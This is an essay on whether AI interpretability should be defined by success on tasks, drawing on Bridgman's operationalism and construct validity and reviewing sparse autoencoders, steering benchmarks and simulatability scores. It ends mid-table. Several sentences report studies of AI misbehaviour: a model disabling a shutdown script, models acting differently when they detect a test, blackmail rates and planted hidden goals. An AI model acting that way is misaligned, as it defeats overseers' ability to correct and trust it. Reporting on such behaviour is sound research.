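# Operational Definitions of Interpretability and Philosophical Accounts of Explanation

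## Interpretability, explanation and operational definitions: the background

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. Its researchers have never agreed on what counts as success. Many use a task-based definition, under which a model, or a method for studying models, is interpretable to the degree that someone can use it for a task, such as predicting the model's outputs or repairing a fault. Other researchers, along with a number of philosophers of science, want an explanation that correctly states why the model behaves as it does, whether or not it helps anyone with a task. Physicists and psychologists had a similar dispute in the twentieth century over operational definitions, which define a concept by the procedure used to measure it.

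### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The adjustable numbers are its weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. To process a sentence, the program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers then transform these lists. A typical step takes a list *h*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*₁, adds some further weights *b*₁, passes each entry through a simple function σ (one that replaces negative numbers with zero, for example), and multiplies the result by a second table:

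*W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The network's output is a probability for each possible next token.

Engineers choose the form of the calculation and a measure of error. Training then sets the weights automatically, adjusting them in small steps over a vast number of examples to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network will follow. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

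Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number in the calculation, record every activation, and rerun the whole thing with one number changed. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. But the numbers are unlabelled, and a neuron, meaning a single entry in one of the intermediate lists, often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things, so its value on a given sentence may reveal very little. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that the obvious parts of a network often don't correspond to any functional role, and that many different algorithms can solve the same task, so correct outputs don't reveal which algorithm a network uses. The full list of numbers describes the calculation, but in too much detail to answer the questions people usually have, such as whether a model turned down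 a loan because of the applicant's income or her postcode.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside networks for the parts and interactions that produce a behaviour. One standard way to describe a network more coarsely is to identify a circuit, a subset of its components and connections that they credit with one behaviour. They test this by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this by setting neurons to zero, while *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) fixes components at their average value over the training data. One example in *Sparse Transformer* measures the probability that the network gives to the token "eat" after a certain prompt. With every neuron outside an 11-neuron circuit set to zero, "eat" kept 95% of its original probability. With only the circuit's own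 neurons set to zero, it kept 20%. For 14 of 15 further prompts, the same procedure found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the original probability.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. It approximates a list of activations *h* by *Dz*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and nearly all entries of *z* are zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given feature is active and try to name it.

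### A word without an agreed meaning

None of these tools comes with a definition of what it means to have interpreted the network. Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and concluded that people used the word "interpretability" to mean more than one thing.

Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons. Some wanted to trust the model, which might mean being confident that it is accurate or being willing to hand over control to it. If trust only means confidence in accuracy, a good test score is enough and interpretation adds nothing. Others wanted to find causes in the world, to know whether a model would work in new surroundings, to give a human decision-maker more information, or to check for discrimination. On Lipton's reading, all these motives reflect a gap between the score that training optimises and what people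 care about once the model is in use. In his example, a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave asthma patients a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away.

The notions of interpretability differed as well. Some authors called a model transparent if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, others if each part had an intuitive meaning, and others if the training procedure had provable properties. A separate group of papers offered post-hoc explanations, such as a verbal justification or a list of similar past cases, which may be informative without describing how the model works. In practice, a model can satisfy one of these definitions but not another. A very deep decision tree can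 be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A linear model's training is well understood, but its parts lose their intuitive meaning if engineers have heavily processed its inputs to make it competitive. So the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true on some definitions and false on others. Lipton asked researchers to specify a definition whenever they make a claim about interpretability, and to name an objective and show evidence of meeting it whenever they offer post-hoc explanations.

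Even his own term "simulatability" has since changed meaning. He used it for a person's ability to step through the model's calculation. Later researchers mostly use it for how well an explanation lets a person, or another model, predict the explained model's outputs, which is a much weaker requirement.

Ten years of proposals have mainly produced more definitions of interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) still found no agreed definition and proposed its own, but concedes that checking it directly is intractable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) also treats the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question. *GFGE* (2026) distinguishes five capacities, including the interpretability of a model, the explainability of a single result, and the interpretability of the explanation itself, and states that none of them guarantees fidelity or causal validity.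 Narrower terms are also used inconsistently. For example, Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" sometimes refers to a component inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

One way to settle what "interpretability" means is to define it by a measurement. The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim took a step toward this in 2017, when they proposed evaluating interpretability through tasks. The physicist Percy Bridgman had recommended a more drastic version of this approach for all of physics in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927).

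### Bridgman on length

Bridgman's laboratory at Harvard produced pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways to measure them, as Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Bridgman had also taught Einstein's special theory of relativity, and it troubled him that physicists had talked for so long about distant events happening "at the same time" without saying how anyone would tell. He responded by tying concepts to procedures, writing that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

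His main example was length. One can measure a plot of land by laying a rod along it end over end and counting. This is impossible between the earth and the moon, but one can send out a light signal, time its return, and calculate the distance as *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time. The rod has to touch what it measures, whereas the light signal method relies on assumptions about how light travels. Since the operations differ, Bridgman held that the concepts differ too, and he distinguished "tactual" from "optical" length. He accepted a single name for both as a convenience, because the two procedures agree within experimental error wherever both are possible, but he warned that more accurate instruments might one day show that their results differ.

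The same reasoning applies to ablation. Setting a neuron to zero and fixing it at its average are different operations, so a strict follower of Bridgman would treat what they measure as two quantities until someone showed that the results agree.

"Operationalism" covers two positions that are easily confused. The strict thesis is that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. In the more modest practice, a researcher uses an operation as a working measure of a concept whose meaning goes beyond it, and expects to revise the measure. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. Chang cites the philosopher Uljana Feest for the view that psychologists who gave such definitions were specifying their use of a term only partially and provisionally. An example from interpretability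 is *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which scores an explanation of a single weight by how much of the effect of ablating that weight it accounts for. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out some of what one might want from a full understanding of the weight, but defends the test as concrete and a natural place to start.

### Objections to the strict thesis

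The philosopher Carl Hempel complained that if each way of measuring temperature defines its own concept, the concepts will multiply endlessly with the instruments, and science will lose the simple, unified account of nature it was after. Chang treats this as a serious worry. Bridgman, by contrast, did not presume that there was one concept of length, and thought unity had to be demonstrated. That caution seems fair, but it still has a serious drawback. If every interpretability benchmark defined its own concept, two research groups with different benchmarks could not even disagree about whether a model is interpretable.

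A more damaging objection is that a concept means more than any one test of it. Donald Gillies, another philosopher of science, pointed out that if the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid and nobody can ask whether it measures the right thing.

Yet people do ask whether a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure, and sometimes they find that it does not. Chang gives the example of Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter, whose kilns were too hot for any thermometer. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and based a temperature scale on the amount of shrinkage. Converted to Fahrenheit, the scale put the welding heat of iron at 12,777 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that this could not be right. Silver, for instance, melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, and neither the fuel burned nor the draught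 of air could account for the enormous further rise that Wedgwood's figures implied. Daniell based this argument on what else people knew about heating things, not on readings from a better thermometer. On the strict thesis he had nothing to object to, since "temperature" in that range meant the shrinkage of clay.

By 1938 Bridgman himself admitted that his equation of meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He came to count calculation and other "paper-and-pencil" work as operations, and he allowed theorists to use concepts that were not directly measured, so long as the theory was connected to measurement somewhere. At a symposium in 1953 he said of operationalism, "I have created a Frankenstein", and rejected the word because it suggested a dogma. By his own later account, he had wanted to encourage a habit of analysing science into things that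 people do. Chang doubts that Bridgman ever meant to advance a general theory of meaning, though he also finds remarks in the 1927 book that reveal an impulse towards one. The strict version nevertheless became the famous one, and philosophers largely abandoned it.

### Construct validity

Psychologists had to go further because they routinely used tests for qualities, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. They turned to construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that the issue arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined". In their example, a theorist who uses "hunger" to mean a need in the tissues will not accept hours since feeding as equivalent, because that measure leaves out how much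 energy the animal has spent.

In their main example, a questionnaire correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support the claim that the questionnaire predicts sweating, but not the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition. The investigator needs further evidence to tell these apart. For example, a correlation with friends' ratings of tenseness would support the anxiety interpretation, and the lack of any relation to career aims would count against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws that link a concept to other concepts and to observations its nomological network. An interpretation of a test is justified when the test behaves as the network predicts. People can even come to trust a test more than the standard they first judged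 it by. They first accepted the mercury thermometer because it agreed roughly with what felt hot, and they now trust it over their skin.

The same test can therefore be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

One of their shorter cases closely resembles interpretability. Psychologists had defined empathy operationally as a judge's ability to observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended on several traits that affect how the judge perceives anyone, so a high score was not evidence of skill in reading a particular person. Simulatability scores can mislead in the same way, because someone who already knows how language models tend to answer may predict a particular model's answers well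 without help from the explanation.

Psychologists still disagree about what validity requires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account with two later ones and applies all three to tests of language models. Messick and Kane require support for how people interpret and use a score. Borsboom sets a stricter requirement, that the quality being measured exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for capabilities such as reasoning, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. He also warns of construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out relevant parts of its concept. Borsboom's requirement may be easier to meet for explanations of networks than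 for capabilities, because weights and activations clearly exist and cause the outputs, but it remains uncertain whether a given explanation has picked out the right ones.

The 11-neuron circuit that kept 95% of the network's probability can serve as a test case. If explaining the behaviour means keeping the probability, then the behaviour has been explained, and it makes no sense to ask whether 95% on this measure is a good sign. If the score is evidence of an explanation, one can ask what else might have produced it. Answering that requires a conceptual account, a theory of what an explanation is that does not depend on any one way of measuring it, and philosophers of science have proposed several. The positions in the dispute differ on whether a test of interpretability defines the word or is evidence of something the word already meant.

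## The case for defining interpretability by success on a task

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) started from a dictionary definition and called a system interpretable if it can be explained or presented to people in terms they understand. This leaves open what counts as an explanation. They wrote that "a formal definition of explanation remains elusive," noting that some scholars took explanations to be logical proofs while others looked for a mechanism. They proposed to derive operational definitions from data instead, by finding out which explanations help people with which tasks.

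At the time, researchers mostly either showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must somehow be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, and looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They didn't find this unreasonable, since people are the right judges of what people can understand. But it gave no way to tell whether two rule lists are equally interpretable, or to compare a model that uses few input features with one that relies on few example cases.

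### Where people need explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that many systems, such as software that sorts mail by postal code, need no interpretation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because engineers have tested the system for long enough to trust it. The need arises when the people building a system cannot write down everything they want from it, and so cannot optimise or test for what is missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the error in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but cannot do the same for a requirement that is missing from the specification.

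They gave five such situations. A scientist who wants knowledge cannot say in advance what form it will take. Engineers cannot list every scenario in which a complicated system might fail. A lender may want a fair classifier but be unable to encode fairness fully, and may not think of a particular bias until it turns up. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Even when people can define two goals exactly, such as privacy and accuracy, they may not know how to balance them until they see the case. An explanation lets someone check for what the score leaves out. Where researchers have formalised a criterion, as they have with some kinds of privacy and fairness, they can work on it directly and don't need interpretability.

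This argument is a problem for any task-based definition. If people need explanations because they cannot measure what they want, then a task with a measurable score must leave out part of what they want. Experimenters can partly avoid this by using cases where they know what is missing and the person with the explanation does not. For example, they can plant a bias in a model and see whether the explanation leads people to it. Success would be some evidence that the method also helps people find biases nobody planted, but it would not measure how many they miss.

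### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how closely they match the system's real use. An application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task. If a hospital wants explanations to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter measures whether doctors diagnose better with them, ideally comparing the results with those from explanations written by human experts. This is slow and expensive, but it tests whether the system serves its purpose.

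A human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so that volunteers without special training can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (a test of simulatability), or say what change to the input would produce a different output. The simpler task lets an experimenter isolate one factor, such as how well people follow an explanation when they have very little time.

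A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as the number of features in a model, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the property matters, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

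The levels are supposed to support one another, but the paper leaves open which proxies suit which applications. As a way to find out, it describes a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. Factorising the table might reveal a few dimensions that predict which method will suit a new problem. The paper's guesses include whether the user wants to understand the whole model or a single decision, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and moderating social media posts might need similar explanations, because both involve a quick decision about one case. Filling the table would take a lot of work, since every cell needs an experiment.

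So a researcher who uses a convenient score to measure interpretability needs evidence that it tracks performance on real tasks. This requirement makes the position a modest operationalism, closer to Tolman's measure of hunger than to Bridgman's strict thesis.

The newest scheme in this tradition, from Sanchez and Yu's *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), is considerably more demanding and grades methods on five tiers. Even the lowest tier requires that the model predict well, that the interpretation reflect the model's internal decision-making, and that a particular audience find it useful for a particular task. Higher tiers add review by independent experts, stable results that different groups understand in the same way, and tests on dozens of datasets. The top tier requires that someone act on the interpretation, for instance by running a new laboratory experiment,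 and get a good result. Their main example is the iterative random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees and looks for variables that keep appearing together on the same branches. In a study of heart disease, researchers mixed the gene interactions it proposed with middle-ranked and random ones, and biologists reviewed them without knowing which were which. This was a sensible precaution because experts can often come up with an explanation for a random pair of genes too.

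### Four arguments for using tasks

A shared task lets researchers compare very different methods. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, whereas a linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property. Researchers can easily test which is better at detecting harmful requests, even though it is hard to say which describes a network better.

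Tasks also make failure visible. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) contrast interpretability with mainstream machine learning, where new methods have to beat established benchmarks and researchers have moved from toy problems to realistic ones. Interpretability researchers face no such pressure, so they can publish an elaborate but wrong description of a circuit, and the mistake may never be discovered.

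A related worry is self-deception. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reports that "it is easy to fool ourselves when doing research" and recommends checking insights in terms that don't come from interpretability itself. Suppose a researcher thinks a model represents the fact that someone is testing it. She could report that a certain feature affects the output and that the texts which activate it look like tests, but this relies on her own reading of the feature. The team would find it more convincing if she built a direction from prompts about testing, added it to the activations, and saw the model's rate of blackmail change, a result that depends little on her reading.

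Finally, researchers can go ahead with their work while philosophers disagree. Nanda's team said its new programme no longer counted as mechanistic interpretability, but added, "Semantics are unimportant here." *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this attitude with the pragmatism of William James and John Dewey, which treats two theories as equivalent if they yield the same predictions and interventions. The paper also warns that pragmatism can become an excuse for claiming success on easy proxies.

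Only this last argument supports defining interpretability by success on a task. The other three support requiring a task, and someone who thinks interpretability means finding the true mechanism could accept those three.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Nanda's team used to aim at reverse-engineering networks completely. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would provide an interpretable representation of any activation. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations while keeping few features active. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given reduction in error meant, or how small the error had to be before the features became useful. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but it wasn't realistic. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned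 much in the first half of 2024.

The team then tried a task that it could describe without mentioning interpretability, which was detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025. They had expected sparse autoencoders to do well because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals). They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

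Linear probes trained on the original activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

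The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team then cleaned up the data. The cleanup may have made the comparison harder for the autoencoders, because the linear probes might otherwise have learned the formatting. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such accidental correlations about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same group, also suggested that reconstruction error might be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

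DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because of this and similar work elsewhere, but it did not conclude that they were useless. Nanda said in his talk that they are good at suggesting hypotheses when a researcher doesn't know what is happening in a model, but do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Researchers could not have found this difference by measuring reconstruction error.

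The task did not explain the failure, however. Smith and colleagues considered that the model may have no single representation of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended while the linear probe picks up a mixture of many concepts. The autoencoder may also have missed a representation that does exist. Which explanation is correct made little difference to how the team should spend its time, but it is very important to anyone who wants to know whether the autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses.

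### Tasks that test understanding

One objection is that tasks like these measure usefulness rather than understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one study it cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The team concedes that this test was imperfect, because the second group's dataset contained some plainly suspicious training documents and a good text search could reveal much of the answer.

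More generally, the team accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. In one of its examples, researchers studied how extra training turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought. They noticed that the two versions differed most at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider a step. They guessed that the original model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

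That experiment is good evidence for an explanation, and equally good for someone who rejects task-based definitions. Once "task" covers any prediction that could turn out false, the position comes close to the claim that researchers should test explanations experimentally, which few people would dispute. The team's more contentious view is that even ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by its results on tasks. The team allows for less directed work, but recommends limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks and then looking for a task that would confirm the findings.

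Some researchers find this too restrictive. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses tasks as a final check but finds them less helpful during the research. Researchers there began one project with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is, and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to that character. A reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected science might produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much to favour it. They still expect researchers to do too much of it, because it is the work many researchers enjoy most.

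### Actionable interpretability

Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if it yields insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action is a decision that someone would not have made without the insight. For example, a developer might remove bad training data, or a doctor might override a prediction.

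They rate actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A detailed but untested proposal for auditing scientific models would score high on concreteness and low on validation. One study extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. It scores high on both dimensions.

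Work can be low on both dimensions and still be valuable. Orgad and colleagues mention research that described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory, with keys and values. It proposed no action, but other researchers later used it to develop ways of editing facts in a model. Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work "imperative". They say they do not disagree with David Bau, who has defended curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They want researchers to keep track of actionability, but do not demand it from every paper.

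Some of their criteria are not about usefulness. For methods that change a model's behaviour, they ask whether the explanation identifies the components that cause the behaviour. Researchers can check this by intervening on those components and seeing whether the predicted change follows while unrelated behaviour stays the same. The proposal treats this criterion as separate from whether anyone can understand the explanation. Both this proposal and that of Sanchez and Yu therefore require an explanation to be correct as well as useful, so neither is a purely task-based definition.

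### Competing with prompting and fine-tuning

If only success on the task counts, it should not matter whether a method involves interpretation. Orgad and colleagues accept this, and criticize interpretability researchers for "grading on a curve" by comparing their methods only with one another instead of with whatever an engineer would otherwise do.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison for steering, which here means getting a model to bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each of the layers they studied, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Some methods altered the model's activations as it ran. The alternatives were simply to ask for the concept in the prompt, or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples. Another language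 model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent English (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

The combined score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so forcing the bridge into every sentence doesn't help a method if it ruins the answer. In a separate test, the methods had to detect whether a text contained the concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

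| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT, the best version) | 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
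| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Sparse autoencoders did badly on both tests. A classifier that only counted words, and never looked inside the model, was much better at detection. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, and choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection without improving steering. Someone who defined interpretability by detection would therefore rank the methods differently from someone who defined it by steering, and Bridgman would have said that they were measuring two different things.

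Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoders did poorly partly because of bad feature labels, since the automatic system that wrote the labels tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore relabelled features using the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With labels from several of the forums, autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, but they still did not match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag, and these steered better than random features even under their old labels. Their result therefore shows that some features steer well, but the typical feature may still steer poorly.

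They also question whether prompting is a fair comparison, since developers train these models to follow prompts. They think steering by features, which damages the model in a controlled way, is valuable for research but not very useful in a product. If turning up a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence for the label, whether or not a prompt would have produced more baseball.

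If interpretability were defined strictly by success on a task, *AxBench* would show that prompting is the most interpretable way to control a model, which few people would accept. In the paper, Wu and colleagues credit their new method, ReFT-r1, with "the interpretability advantages that prompting lacks", so they must mean something by "interpretability" that their steering score does not measure.

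### Whether the concept is still needed

One could respond by giving up the word "interpretability." Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argued that this and related terms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. She added that without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical definition captures it. This objection applies to operational definitions as much as to any other, unless they are meant only to stipulate what the word means.

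Krishnan also argued that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. Insisting on interpretability, she wrote, "artificially constrains the solution space" by treating one possible solution as the problem. An account of what caused an output also may not justify it. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, a summary that takes its title from hers, quotes her comparison with someone who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons fired.

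Casper (2023) gives the engineer's version of this case in *EIS II*, a post that tells a parable about a real incident. In 2015, a Google image service labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice studies the network in great detail, identifies the neurons and weights that seem responsible, and publishes five kinds of evidence for her hypothesis. When another researcher edits the model based on her findings, it starts to classify gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few Black people are in it, and suggests retraining on a more representative set, which mostly solves the problem. Casper concludes that interpretability tools are "entirely fungible" with other ways to describe, test and debug a model. On this view, a circuit, a test score and a known bias in the data are all just information that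 may help.

Casper made the story up, so it can't show how often Bob's approach wins. One of his readers added that Google, at least as of 2018, had actually stopped the service from labelling anything as a gorilla. If the task were only to prevent the offensive label, this would be a complete success. Another reader defended a separate standard for young technologies, because early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in nearly every respect, yet people were right to keep working on them.

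Krishnan conceded that she had not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, were persuaded that other solutions exist, but replied that this is no reason to stop defining interpretability, particularly when people keep conflating the various terms.

A more practical reply is that ordinary testing can show that a model fails without showing why. Orgad and colleagues point to problems that persist in larger models, such as false statements and biases, and argue that even a partial account of the cause can rule out some repairs and suggest others. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that examining a model's mechanisms could expose a faulty process behind an output that would otherwise pass, provided that interpretability researchers make reproducible, falsifiable claims.

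But some of a model's failures can be explained without looking inside it. Bob's diagnosis was an explanation too, and it came from the training data. Nanda's team did not need activations either when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish its assigned maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

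The reply is stronger where two explanations predict the same behaviour in every test run from outside the model. A model may behave well because it has good aims, or because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers made progress on this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering the model's activations so that it was less likely to treat the situation as a test.

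## How four task-based measures work

A task-based definition depends heavily on which task researchers choose and how they score it. Four current measures test different things: whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs, whether a description of a feature matches where the feature is active, how small a circuit can be and still perform its function, and whether an investigator can find a goal that someone planted in a model.

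### Simulatability

Researchers test simulatability in two ways. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the model's output for an altered version of the input. For instance, someone who reads that a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's low income might predict its decision on a similar applicant who earns more.

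Forward simulation can be trivially easy, because some explanations contain the answer. One popular method, LIME, approximates the model's behaviour around an input with a simple linear formula, and its explanations include the predicted output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. Each participant studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The participant then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. The measure is the change in accuracy. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong, so that people could not do well just by working out the correct answer.

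One study tested five explanation methods on 32 students, using one model that classified film reviews and another that predicted people's incomes. Few of the methods clearly helped. LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and a method that explains a decision by showing a similar known case raised it by almost 10 points in counterfactual tests. The students' ratings of the explanations did not seem to predict how much they helped in the counterfactual test.

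More recent studies apply the counterfactual test to language models, and often use other language models to make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, uses the test to compare the reasons models give for their own answers with lists of the most influential parts of the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest effort to turn the test into a general score.

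The researchers begin with a record from a real dataset, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and type of chest pain, and ask a model whether the patient has heart disease. The model gives an answer and an explanation. The researchers then pick another record from the dataset that differs from the first in at most two features. A separate language model, the predictor, receives both records and the first answer, and predicts the original model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The original model then answers for the second patient, so the researchers can see which predictions were right.

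If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ is its accuracy with them, the simulatability gain is *A*₁ − *A*₀. Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

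Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 answers right without explanations and 79 right with them. The gain is 9 percentage points, and NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations have removed 30% of the errors. For a second model that is easier to predict, the predictor might go from 90 right answers to 93. The gain is only 3 points, but NSG is again 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30. One more correct answer would raise NSG by 0.10 for the second model but by only about 0.03 for the first, so NSG becomes unreliable when the predictor is already nearly perfect. NSG also measures only the net change. The predictor that went from 70 to 79 might have corrected 15 mistakes and made 6 new ones.

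Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered medical diagnosis, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about who should die in a car accident. Five predictors made the predictions, and the results are averages over all five. The explanations helped for every model. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and these five models show the spread:

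| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
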